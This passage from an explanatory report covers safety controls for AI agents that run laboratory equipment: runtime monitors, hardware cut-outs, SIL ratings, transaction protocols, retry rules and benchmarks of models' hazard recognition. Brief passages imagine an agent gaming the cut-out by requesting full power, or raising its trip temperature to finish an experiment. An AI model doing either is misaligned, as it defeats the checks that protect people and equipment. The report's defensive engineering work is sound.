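Another approach passes the agent's commands through unchanged until they become dangerous, then replaces them. In the *Simplex* design, a monitor watches the state and switches control from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one. Simplex is a form of *runtime assurance*, which is software that checks and overrides commands while a system is running.

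Hobbs and colleagues begin with a case from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this without understanding the pilot because it only had to predict whether its own manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

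The same calculation works for a heater. Before each command, the monitor simulates one more second of the agent's command followed by the backup, which switches the power off. If the simulated liquid stays below 80 °C, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while switching the power off can still keep the liquid below the limit. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, so they don't have to repeat this when the laboratory changes language models. The prediction still depends on an accurate model of the heater.

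The backup must lead to a safe state, a condition in which the equipment can be left without further harm. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup may be a circle it can fly repeatedly. For the incubator on the example bench, the backup should be an ordinary thermostat set to 37 °C, not a shutdown. For a reaction that gives off heat, the backup would probably stop the reagent pump and keep the stirrer and cooling running.

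The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the agent. If it returns control as soon as the state is safe, the agent may heat the liquid straight back to the limit, and the repeated switching will wear out the heater's relay. The monitor could instead wait until the liquid has cooled to 70 °C, or until a person has found out what went wrong.

False alarms matter too. The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. One pilot thought a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Scientists who lose several overnight runs to false alarms may do the same.

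The F-16's system does not act if a part it relies on has failed, since a wrong manoeuvre could fly the aircraft into the ground. A heater should do the opposite and switch off if its thermometer wire breaks.

### Protection outside the software

Filters and monitors both need a working computer. Some protective devices do not.

| Device | When it acts | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
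| Thermal cut-out | Its own sensor gets too hot | Disconnects the heater | The reaction may go on heating itself |
| Relief valve | Pressure passes a set value | Lets gas or liquid out | The contents have to go somewhere safe |
| Emergency stop | A person presses it | Usually cuts power to moving parts | Nobody may be there at night |
| Mechanical timer | The time runs out | Disconnects the heater | It does not measure temperature |

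The timer is crude but useful, because it limits the heat delivered even if the thermometer is faulty. A 500-watt heater that runs for four minutes delivers 120 kilojoules, enough to warm 500 g of water from 20 °C to about 77 °C. The same energy would boil 250 g of water. Limiting the energy in advance is especially important for very fast processes. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which can pass 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, before a person could react.

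Engineers size a relief valve to release gas as fast as the worst credible reaction would produce it. If an agent proposes a more violent reaction, the valve may be too small even if it works as designed.

Some laboratories add their own cut-outs. *BABY 1L* (2025) describes a fusion experiment in which heaters keep salt molten at over 600 °C. The main controllers use sensors inside the heating elements, which provide little information about a nearby epoxy plate, and the researchers did not know the plate's composition. They therefore added an alarm controller that cuts power to one of the heaters if the top of the plate reaches 75 °C.

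*Extended thermal cycling of ATLAS ITk strip modules* (2025) describes a similar device for equipment that repeatedly heats and cools parts of a particle detector, so that the equipment can run unattended overnight. The device has its own temperature sensors and a small microprocessor board, and it disconnects the power if the sensors detect overheating. Opening the lid triggers a separate interlock on the high-voltage supply. Both additions are sensible, but a laboratory also needs to know how often such a device would fail when needed.

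### Safety integrity levels

Process engineers call this kind of protection a *safety instrumented function*. It consists of a sensor that detects a dangerous condition, logic that decides what to do, and a part that acts, such as a relay or a valve. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 covers the process industries, such as chemical plants. Both grade these functions by *safety integrity level*, or SIL. For a function that is needed at most once a year, the levels are:

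| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

If the heater's normal control fails dangerously once every five years, and the laboratory will accept a fire at most once in 1,000 years, the cut-out may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which is within the SIL 2 range.

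The function's failure rate is roughly the sum of its parts' failure rates. If the sensor fails 0.3% of the time, the logic 0.05% and the relay 1%, the total is about 1.35%, which is only SIL 1. The relay's 1% assumes that it sticks unnoticed about once in 50 years and that staff test it once a year, so on average it has been stuck for six months when someone finds out. Monthly tests reduce the relay's rate to about 0.08%, and the whole function then fails about 1 time in 230. The standards also require evidence about how people designed, programmed and maintained the function, so a good estimate of the failure rate is not enough to give a homemade interlock a SIL rating.

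An agent can undermine these figures if it learns to request full power and let the cut-out control the temperature, because the cut-out may then trip several times a day. At that rate, the liquid will overheat almost every time the relay sticks, or about once in 50 years from the relay alone. For functions in frequent use, the standards therefore measure dangerous failures per hour instead. A laboratory should investigate each trip as a fault.

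The cut-out should not share a sensor with the agent's control software. If they share a thermometer that sticks at a low reading once every 20 years, the software keeps heating and the cut-out does nothing, so the powder overheats each time. If the cut-out has its own sensor and fails 1 time in 230, the powder overheats about once in 4,600 years.

Shared software is just as risky, since one bad update could disable both the heater control and its protection. An agent with access to the same computer might also raise the trip temperature to finish an experiment. The agent can safely read the cut-out's status to help it plan, but it should have no way to change the cut-out's settings.

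### Safe-ROS: a verified stop

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a safety instrumented function built for a four-wheeled robot meant to inspect nuclear sites. The robot uses ROS, a popular software framework for robots, and its ordinary navigation software can occasionally choose an unsafe path. The safety function's only rule is to stop the robot if an obstacle is within 5 cm. A short separate program applies this rule to data from a laser scanner. Another program passes speed commands to the wheels and replaces them with zero when the first program requests a stop.

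The researchers checked the first program with a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program. The check confirmed that whenever the program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. For the second program, they proved that a stop request always produces a speed of zero. That proof covers a simplified model of the program's logic, not the Python code on the robot.

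The researchers also tested the whole system. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the function stopped the robot several times, even after they had adjusted the navigation software to keep it further from obstacles. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time.

The tests matter because the proof covers little of the physical system. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker could not handle explicit times. The program also records "stopped" as soon as it sends the stop signal, without measuring the robot's speed, so the proof would hold even if the brakes had failed.

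Like a setpoint check, the 5 cm rule ignores momentum. At half a metre per second, the robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. If its messages take that long to arrive, it reaches the obstacle before it starts to brake. A better rule would increase the distance with speed.

The prototype's safety function is also less independent of the navigation software than Benjumea and colleagues want. The two share a laser scanner and a computer, so a blind scanner would affect both. The researchers say that a final version should use separate computers and redundant sensors.

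They also point out that a robot that stops near a hazard may not be safe, and they hope to build a function that can guide it back to a door. A simple hardware switch could do what the present function does, but it could not guide the robot. Guidance would require stored waypoints and a reliable estimate of the robot's position, and an error in either could send the robot towards the hazard.

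## Carrying out an action, confirming it and recovering from failure

Equipment may fail to carry out a command without the software detecting the failure, as with the Safe-ROS stop signal. For example, a pump can accept a command to deliver 5 ml and deliver nothing.

*Safe-SDL* describes a protocol called CRUTD, which treats each physical action as a *transaction*. Banks use database transactions so that a transfer either moves all the money or leaves both accounts unchanged.

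### From request to confirmed result

On the example bench, vessel 7 can hold 20 ml and contains 12 ml of warm solvent. An agent asks a pump to add 5 ml of reagent. CRUTD processes this request in six phases.

| Phase | What happens | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The agent states the change it wants, and the software logs it with the agent's reasoning | The request names no vessel |
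| Read | The software locks the pump and the vessel, then takes readings from the sensors | Another program is using the vessel |
| Undergo | A digital twin simulates the whole addition | The mixture would overheat halfway through |
| Test | The software compares the simulated path with the limits, allowing for uncertainty | The peak is 79 °C, but the model can be wrong by 3 °C |
| Do | The pump runs while the software watches the sensors | The temperature climbs faster than predicted |
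| Confirm | The software checks the final state and releases the locks | The balance shows an increase of 3 g instead of 5 g |

If a check or the action itself fails, the software aborts the transaction and logs the failure. An abort before "Do" wastes only time, but after that some of the reagent may already be in the vessel.

The log lets people trace an accident back through the readings and the simulation to the original request. It has to include the readings because a transcript of an agent's conversation is not evidence of what the instruments did, as the blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out.

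### Two protocols with the same name

The acronym comes from *UniLabOS* (2025), which describes an operating system for autonomous laboratories. *Safe-SDL*, published two months later by several of the same institutions, kept the letters but changed most of the words they stand for.

| Letter | *UniLabOS* | *Safe-SDL* |
|---|---|---|
| C | Create a record, such as a new bottle | Create a request |
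| R | Read the state | Read the state and lock it |
| U | Update a property, such as a temperature | Undergo simulation |
| T | Transfer material from one place to another | Test against the limits |
| D | Delete an item from the active list | Do the action |

The first version is a list of operations, and the second is a sequence of phases that applies to any operation. "Transfer" connects them. *UniLabOS* added it to the four standard database operations because moving material involves more than editing a record. The software checks a transfer against the physical connections, resource limits and locks. The devices then carry it out, and the software updates the record only after they report success and, where possible, a sensor or camera confirms the result. Without a sensor or camera, confirmation depends on the device's own report.

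*Safe-SDL* presents *UniLabOS* as a working example of its principles. *UniLabOS* has run real equipment, including a chemistry station that made 5.3 g of a purified product, so this style of record-keeping is evidently practical. But its developers leave automatic recovery from physical faults to future work, and the comparison with databases is weakest for recovery.

### What a lock can hold still

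Database locks also work well for physical equipment, provided the software locks a vessel before reading its volume. If it read a volume of 12 ml first, another program could add liquid before the lock took effect, making that reading out of date.

Locks can also cause two actions to block each other. Suppose one action has locked the arm and is waiting for the heater, while another has locked the heater and is waiting for the arm. Neither can continue, and the heater may be hot while they wait. Software can prevent this by locking all the devices an action needs in a single step, or by always locking devices in the same order.

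A locked vessel, unlike a locked database entry, can change without any action by the program that locked it. It goes on cooling, reacting and evaporating, and a chemist can still pick it up. If the simulation takes two minutes, the readings are two minutes old when it ends, so the software should take them again just before "Do".

Databases often release a lock after a time limit in case the program that took it has crashed. But on the bench, that program may have left the arm inside the dosing device. When a lock expires, the device's status should therefore change to "unknown", not "free", until a sensor shows where everything is.

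*UniLabOS* handled a lost connection in a similar way. Its developers deliberately disconnected the computer that ran a battery-assembly station. The scheduler paused the tasks that depended on that station and let a separate mixing station continue. When the connection returned, the two sides reconciled their records.

### What a simulation has to get right

A digital twin must start from the true state and check the whole path, not just its start and end. *Safe-SDL* recommends simple models that run in under a second for routine work, and detailed physics for new materials and extreme conditions. But nobody has yet measured how much heat a new reaction releases, so *Safe-SDL* suggests assuming a high figure until someone does.

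A much narrower simulation can still be useful. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an experiment that traps charged atoms and controls them with lasers. Claude writes the control code. Before a script reaches the hardware, software runs it against simulated devices and lists every operation, such as a voltage or a pulse. The software blocks the script if any value is outside the device's limits, and refers it to a person if it uses a device without listed limits. The simulation doesn't include the atoms, so it can't show whether the experiment makes sense. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* reports that the software approved all of a set of legitimate scripts in the researchers' tests.

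The simulation's main weakness is that it can't fully test code that reacts to measurements. The simulated light detector always returns zero, so the simulation follows only one branch of such code. The example bench would have the same problem with a script that adds cold solvent if the vessel is above 60 °C. If the simulated thermometer always reads 20 °C, the simulation never adds the solvent, and nobody finds out that adding it would make the vessel overflow.

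Testing every branch doesn't work for all scripts, because a script with 20 yes-or-no measurements has more than a million possible paths, and a loop that waits for a measurement may never end. Wang and colleagues therefore limit automatic approval to scripts whose operations do not depend on measurements, though they acknowledge that the check could miss indirectly written code. The agent can still react to results between scripts, because each new script gets its own check. That seems a good pattern for slow chemistry, where the delay from an extra check matters little, but it doesn't work for reactions that need a response within milliseconds.

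Wang and colleagues also save time by letting an identical script run again without a new simulation. This is reasonable for voltage limits, which do not depend on what the last run did. It would be dangerous for a command like "add 5 ml", which is safe when vessel 7 holds 12 ml but causes an overflow when the vessel holds 17 ml. Approval for that command has to cover the starting state as well as the script.

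### How large a difference should count as a failure

After the action, the software compares the prediction with the result, as RABIT does after each command. The two never match exactly, so someone has to choose a tolerance.

Suppose the pump should add 5.0 g, and the balance readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1 g. The pump makes 200 additions a day, and in two of them a bubble reduces the dose to 4.7 g.

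| Tolerance | False alarms | Missed bubbles |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 g | 63 a day | One every three weeks |
| ±0.2 g | 9 a day | One every three days |
| ±0.3 g | One every two days | One a day |

The right tolerance depends on how much harm an undetected short dose would do. ±0.3 g may be fine if a short dose only spoils one of 200 measurements, but nine false alarms a day are worth accepting if it would leave a reactive chemical without enough of the liquid that makes it safe.

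A more precise balance reduces both false alarms and missed bubbles. With a standard deviation of 0.05 g and a tolerance of ±0.15 g, the software would still raise about one false alarm every two days, but it would miss only about one bubble a year.

The software should also check the average error. If a worn seal reduces every dose to 4.9 g, a tolerance of ±0.3 g still passes about 98% of the doses. The average of 25 readings varies by only 0.02 g, so it would clearly show a gap of 0.1 g. *Safe-SDL* treats a persistent gap as a sign of a poor model or a failing sensor, and may restrict operations until someone explains it. A worn pump would produce the same data, so people should check the pump too.

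### Why rollback usually fails

When a database transaction fails, the software restores the old values. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" after an abort but does not explain what that means for a physical action.

Some actions can be reversed. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude tuned the feedback controls that keep a laser at a precise frequency. The software tried about 12,500 combinations and went back to the previous one whenever the laser lost its frequency lock.

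Even with a laser, restoring a setting does not always restore the state. After a large disturbance, the laser can settle at a wrong but stable frequency and stay there when the control returns to its old position. To recover, the agent has to move the control well past that position before easing it back.

Restoring the record after a failed addition does not unmix the reagents, and it can make things worse. Suppose the pump delivers 3 ml of the 5 ml and then jams. If the software restores the old entry, the record shows 12 ml while vessel 7 holds 15 ml. An agent could then add 8 ml, which would fit according to the record, and spill 3 ml. *UniLabOS* rolls its record back when it cannot confirm a transfer. That is correct for a vial that never left its rack, but after a partial addition the software should record a new measurement, or a range of 12 to 17 ml if it cannot measure.

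When an action can't be reversed, the best option may be a *compensating action*, a new action that reduces the harm. For example, if a pump adds 10 ml of acid by mistake, another can add 10 ml of an equally strong base. This neutralises the acid, but leaves the vessel slightly warmer and with 20 ml of extra salt water. A compensating action also has its own preconditions. In this case, the vessel must have room for the 10 ml of base, or it will overflow.

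The options narrow as an experiment goes on.

| Stage | What can still be done |
|---|---|
| The arm holds an empty vessel | Put it back, with nothing lost |
| The vessel holds powder | Store it below 80 °C with a label, or discard it |
| The vessel holds powder and solvent | Store it if the solution is stable, or discard it |
| The reagent is flowing and the reaction gives off heat | Stop the pump, then keep stirring and cooling until the reaction ends |

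The agent can abandon this experiment at any time until the reagent pump starts. Before starting the pump, the software should check everything the rest of the experiment needs, not just the pump's preconditions. If the cooling has failed or the bottle holds only half the reagent needed, it is much better to find out while the vessel contains only a stable solution.

### When stopping is the wrong response

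An emergency stop protects people from moving machinery, and a person in danger should always press it, but it is a poor way to pause an experiment. Agilent's *Emergency stops* warns users of its plate-handling robot that the arm's momentum may keep it moving after a stop, and that they may not be able to resume the run. On the low-cost machine in Science Jubilee's *Tool Crash Detection*, a detected crash immediately disables the motors and resets the control board. The software would presumably then have to find the tool's position again.

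Stopping can leave materials in a bad state. Suppose an arm stops at midnight holding an open vial with 5 ml of solution in a volatile solvent. If 0.5 ml evaporates every hour, only 1 ml remains at eight in the morning. The solution is five times as concentrated, and the solvent vapour has escaped into the room.

Cutting power to a stirrer can be worse. In the earlier example, a pump added a reagent over 30 minutes, and the whole amount could warm the mixture by 90 °C. If the stirrer stops for ten of those minutes while the pump keeps running, a third of the reagent may collect in one place without reacting. When the stirrer restarts, that reagent could warm the mixture by 30 °C almost at once. The pump should stop as soon as the stirrer does, and the stirrer should stay off until someone has worked out how much reagent has built up.

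This also affects the wiring. Agilent recommends a main button that stops the robot and every other device on the same safety circuit, so an engineer has to decide whether to put the stirrer and the cooling on that circuit. If running them cannot hurt anyone, they probably don't belong there.

Each device therefore needs a planned safe state for each likely fault.

| Device | Fault | Safe state |
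|---|---|---|
| Arm holding an open vial of solvent | The agent stops responding | The vial is in a ventilated rack and the arm is parked |
| Arm near a person | A sensor detects contact | The arm is still, with its brakes on |
| Reagent pump | The stirrer fails | The pump is off and the cooling is on |
| Heater | The thermometer gives no reading | The heater is off and the stirrer is on |
| Incubator with cells inside | The control computer crashes | A local thermostat holds 37 °C |
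| Arm carrying cells | The next instrument is busy | The cells are back in the incubator |
| Centrifuge | The load is unbalanced | The rotor has slowed to a stop, and the lid stays locked until then |

The first two rows list different safe states for the same arm because the right response depends on what the arm is holding and who is nearby. If a person is in the way, the arm should stay still even though the solvent will evaporate.

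Existing systems use safe states other than "off". *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes an agent at the University of Washington that watches a machine for copying DNA by repeated heating and cooling. The agent asks the researcher whether to end the run, and if the answer is yes, the machine goes to 4 °C and stays there. In a *UniLabOS* test, equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen switched to a gentler mode when the water became too impure, with the current falling from 1.5 amps to about 0.69. The equipment returned to normal after the water's purity recovered.

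The device or a nearby controller must be able to reach the safe state without the agent. *UniLabOS* lets local computers finish queued tasks when the outside network fails. Finishing the queue would return the cells to the incubator, but it would also start the next heating step, so each task needs a rule for what to do after losing contact.

An agent also stops when it waits for a person's approval. During QuEra's laser work, Claude often paused for confirmation before slightly risky actions, and noze reports that some experiments waited all night. The delay did not harm the laser, but if an arm had been holding an open vial, most of the solvent would have evaporated. An agent should ask for approval before it picks up the vial.

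### Foam at Genentech

The early trials of the Model Hardware Standard give some evidence about how agents recover from real faults. None is an independent test, because the participating organisations ran the trials themselves and Anthropic published their accounts with its own announcement.

Researchers at Genentech asked Claude to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a thick protein solution. It settled on about 140 µl per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which the company's experts considered reasonable. According to noze, Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid.

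Foam was harder to handle. Bubbles change the volume that a pipette draws up and interfere with the sensor that detects the liquid's surface. Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs and tried again in the same well with different settings, which agitated the liquid and produced more bubbles. Buntz also reports that Claude's first response made more foam. After the researchers explained the cause, Claude moved to a clean well and mixed less, and it kept doing so for the rest of the run.

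Tetsuwan Scientific's system responded better when a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent, arranging for a centrifuge to spin them out. Anthropic's announcement describes the agent finding the centrifuge on the network and sending it commands. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports Tetsuwan's own account, which adds that a person carried the samples there and back after a message from the system. Recovery therefore still required a person, although the diagnosis was automatic.

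### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

The Carnegie Mellon researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras, then deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked the action in all six cases before anything moved.

If each fault was tested once, six successes are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%. More importantly, every fault was present before the start, so the trial tested something like the "Read" phase of CRUTD. It did not test what happens if a plate slips or a camera fails while the arm is moving.

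The same agent later repeated an experiment sensibly. It was measuring how a signal changed with concentration, but the strongest samples had saturated the reader. It discarded the plate, halved the top concentration to 100 µg/ml and ran a fresh plate, which gave a good curve. Unlike Claude at Genentech, this agent had identified the cause of the failure and corrected it before trying again.

### QuEra's 700 trials

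QuEra controls atoms with lasers that must stay at exact frequencies. Vibration or a temperature change can break the lock that holds a laser at its frequency, and an expert then needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore it. Claude experimented on a test laser and wrote a program to restore the lock.

QuEra's engineers then disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, without giving the program any information about the disturbance. The program recovered the lock in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easiest faults and 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. No language model was used while the program ran, so the 99.3% measures the reliability of a fixed program, not of an agent making decisions live.

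The program's confirmation step is particularly good. A laser can lock at the wrong frequency and appear normal, so the program reports success only if one signal shows a lock and a separate measurement shows the right wavelength. It correctly reported failure in the five failed trials. QuEra traces all five to one condition of the equipment. If all five failures came from the same type of disturbance, the success rate for that type was only 95%.

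The laser also lost its frequency 43 times during the project without deliberate interference, and it recovered every time. These losses are useful evidence because real faults do not occur in equal batches of 100, but 43 recoveries out of 43 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

QuEra's earlier hand-written program worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze. QuEra's own article gives no success rate for it, and none of these accounts gives the number of trials. If the 58% came from 7 successes in 12 trials, the true rate could be between 28% and 85%. The new program would still be better, provided both faced similar disturbances. The accounts also differ on how long the old program took to write. A QuEra press release (2026) gives two to three weeks for a team of four, whereas noze reports several months.

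### When to try again

The old laser program shows the limits of repeating an action. It could handle only the faults its programmers had listed, so with any other fault, the sixth attempt would fail for the same reason as the first. If each attempt instead had an independent 58% chance of success, six attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.42⁶), about as often as the new program, though they could take 15 minutes.

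Repeating an action therefore makes sense only when something suggests that the next attempt will go differently. After a lost reply, the agent also needs to read the state again, because the pump may already have delivered the liquid. At Genentech, repeating the action caused further damage. So an agent should retry only after identifying the cause of the failure and reading the state again, and only if another attempt cannot make things worse.

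| Failure | What a new check shows | Could repeating make it worse? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer reading gets lost | The network dropped a message | No | Ask for the reading again |
| The pump's reply gets lost | The vessel is 5 g heavier | Yes, by overfilling the vessel | Record the addition as done |
| The gripper misses a vial | The vial is upright and slightly to the left | Not if the arm corrects its position | Try once more |
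| The protein solution foams | There are bubbles in the well | Yes, by making more foam | Use a clean well and mix less |
| The vessel does not seem to warm up | The cause is still unknown | Yes, if the thermometer is stuck | Switch the heater off and call a person |

The rule would prevent many harmless retries if applied strictly, since nobody investigates every lost message. An agent can safely repeat a request that has no physical effect without knowing why the first attempt failed. But some "read" commands do have physical effects, such as a measurement that uses up part of the sample.

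Engineers can make more commands safe to repeat by naming the result instead of the change. "Set the incubator to 37 °C" has the same result however often the agent sends it, but repeating "add 5 ml" adds more liquid each time. "Fill vessel 7 to 17 ml" is safer, as long as the pump controller measures the volume each time. Wang and colleagues add a different protection, in which each automatic approval covers a single call whose contents exactly match those approved, and the software cancels the approval once the call has run.

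Identifying the cause of a failure is likely to be the hardest part of recovery for an agent. noze notes that Claude could not diagnose problems with QuEra's physical hardware because it understood the equipment only through its programs. Limiting the number of attempts helps when the diagnosis is wrong.

The limit on retries can be low, as when a robot picks up a pipette tip. Suppose a pick fails by chance 2% of the time, and in 0.5% of runs the rack is misaligned, so every pick fails. After one failure, the chance that the rack is misaligned is 20%, and another attempt will work about 78% of the time. After two failures, that chance rises to 93%, and a third attempt will work only about 7% of the time. The agent should therefore retry after the first failure and check the rack after the second.

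## How well current AI models track physical state and recognise hazards

An agent that could always tell foam from a software fault might also be able to track the state of the whole bench in its own reasoning. It would know what each vessel holds and what the next action needs, and it would notice hazards that no engineer had listed. Nobody would then have to spend hours entering devices and rules into a separate model. Researchers have tested parts of this ability with written questions, camera images, robots and experimental protocols.

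### Written questions

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on laboratory safety. The test has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with an image, and 404 descriptions of laboratory scenes. For each scene, a model has to list hazards and predict consequences in its own words.

| Task | Best model | Score |
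|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Multiple choice with an image | GPT-4o | 84.96% |
| Predict the consequences | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |
| List the hazards | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |

GPT-4o-mini came first at listing hazards partly because it wrote longer lists, which were more likely to include the expected answers. When every model had to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. A long list is fine for a chemist who wants a reminder before starting work, but it would be a nuisance if each item stopped the equipment.

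On average, the models scored 70% on the most common hazards of a scene but only 53% on the dangers of improper operation, which matter more for an agent that operates the equipment itself. They got multiple-choice questions wrong most often because they misjudged which risk took priority. Models also made factual errors. GPT-4o, for example, claimed that benzene and carbon tetrachloride make each other more toxic because both damage the liver, but their effects only add up.

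These models are about two years old, and newer ones probably score higher, at least on the multiple-choice questions. Improvement may be less steady on the scenes, where Zhou and colleagues found that newer and larger models did not consistently beat older and smaller ones.

### Images from a robot's cameras

A written description of a scene leaves a model less to work out, because the writer has already chosen which details to mention. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, March 2026) tests models on images instead. The benchmark covers 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, seen from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. One part consists of 1,439 questions, and in the other, models have to identify what is unsafe, explain the danger and write a plan. In the more dangerous scenes, the correct plan is to stop and alert someone, or to refuse the task.

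Sun and colleagues tested more than 30 models. The table shows four of them, with people trained in the field for comparison.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Risk underestimated in dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

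GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score, but it underestimated the risk in about a third of the dangerous scenes. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o had identical multiple-choice results, but their safety scores were almost ten points apart, so a laboratory could not have used the multiple-choice test to choose between them. The figures in the last column appear to come from about 70 scenes, so differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

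The safety score is an average of ten measures, not the share of plans that were safe. Two of them measure how well a model spots what is unsafe. GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe factors that experts had marked, but only about 42% of the factors it named were on the experts' list. In a scene with ten unsafe factors, it would find roughly seven and name about ten others that the experts had not marked. Some of these might be real hazards that the experts overlooked, but a robot that stopped for all of them would rarely finish an experiment.

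Using another language model to approve the plans may not solve this. A model that graded GPT-4o's plans on whether they were workable and safe gave them 78% on average, but only 33% of the plans matched what the experts would have done. For plans written by people, the two figures were 88% and 85%. A plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, so the 33% probably understates the quality of GPT-4o's plans. But the gap between the two figures is much wider for GPT-4o's plans than for people's, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the grader missed subtle violations.

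GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet also did substantially worse on safety when the prompt contained no explicit safety rules. Glassware was another weakness, as maps of which parts of an image most influenced a model's answer showed a bias towards solid, high-contrast objects over clear containers. Some GPT models did well at detecting transparent vessels in the earlier test *From Sensing to Reasoning*, but finding a flask on request is easier than noticing one while planning something else.

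The gap between models and people may be smaller now, because developers have released stronger models since March and the Claude models in this test were already from 2025.

### Completing a task and completing it safely

A correct plan can still fail when a robot carries it out. *SafeLab*, a simulated benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has 64 laboratory tasks and 6,400 expert demonstrations. It tested five *policies*, programs that turn camera images and other readings into robot movements. It recorded how often each one completed the task, and how often it did so without a safety violation.

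The rate of safe completion was more than 30 percentage points lower than the overall completion rate in all three areas tested: handling liquids, operating instruments and rearranging glassware. If a policy completes 80% of its tasks, a 30-point gap means it completes only 50% safely, so three in every eight apparent successes include a spill, too much force or some other violation. A check on the final state alone would pass all of these, but checking an invariant such as "no liquid leaves the vessel" would detect the spills.

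The developers then trained a small additional program that adjusts each movement within fixed bounds and leaves the original policy unchanged. In simulation, it raised the rate of safe completion by 33 to 43 percentage points. However, because the program is learned, engineers can inspect the bounds on its corrections much more easily than the reasons for any particular correction.

### Language models controlling robots

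The policies in *SafeLab* specialise in movement. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether general language models can control robots too. They gave twelve models from several companies control of simulated robots and, in a few informal trials, a real four-legged one. Anthropic was partly testing its own products, though it reports many failures.

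The results depended heavily on how much of the work other software did.

| What the language model controlled | Result |
|---|---|
| An arm's individual movements | The best model completed 5.5% of kitchen-style tasks, and several completed none |
| A program it wrote to balance a four-legged robot | Several newer models kept the robot upright for nearly two seconds |
| Walking commands, with a trained policy moving the legs | Models managed simple navigation but failed when they had to keep track of position for long |
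| An arm, with a trained policy proposing each movement | Models completed far more tasks than without the policy |

In the last arrangement, the language model could accept, change or replace each proposed movement. On familiar tasks, every model did worse than the policy alone. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models tested, did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often. On three new tasks that the policy could not complete at all, some models did better, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

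Keeping track of the robot's position was the main obstacle to navigation. No model managed to steer the real robot once around the office corridors. Sometimes a model wrongly concluded that the robot had turned into a corridor, and then turned it again. Each later command was sensible given this wrong state estimate. In another trial, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot towards a glass door because the target table was reflected in it, and a person had to stop the robot.

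Exact readings improved performance, while extra pictures mostly did not. A compass heading given as text improved navigation in every configuration tested. For the arm, a cursor that showed which object it was on and the distance to that object raised Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. This suggests that a separate record of positions and volumes is useful even to an agent that reasons well.

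The researchers also deleted most of a model's history during arm tasks, keeping the first ten turns and the last six or twelve. Only one model performed significantly worse, which suggests that the others relied mainly on recent events. That is adequate for putting a plate on a stove, but on the example bench, an agent relying on recent events could fail to account for vessel 7 having overheated an hour earlier, because the latest picture would not show it.

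Speed is another limit. With extensive reasoning, a typical response from two of the Claude models took 15 to 60 seconds. The heater in the earlier example can warm the powder by 0.5 °C per second, so the temperature could rise by 7.5 to 30 °C before the agent replied. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between responses in the balancing tests, so those results assume an agent with no delay. They expect later models to control robots better.

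### AutoLabs: checking its own protocols

Writing a protocol needs no quick reactions and suits language models much better. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a large liquid-handling robot. The researchers compared 20 configurations, with one agent or several, with or without calculation tools, and with different kinds of self-checking. Each configuration wrote protocols for five experiments, ten times each. The easiest experiment was a set of eight calibration samples, and the hardest involved timed reactions and transfers between plates.

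The underlying models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer models may do better. Switching from GPT-4o to o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, made the largest difference to the chemical amounts. In one experiment, an additive came as a 1% solution, so getting 0.2% of the additive in 500 µl required 100 µl of the solution, which contains 1 µl of pure additive. GPT-4o tended to treat the solution as pure. Adding only 1 µl would give a hundredth of the intended dose, and a robot would carry out that instruction without reporting an error.

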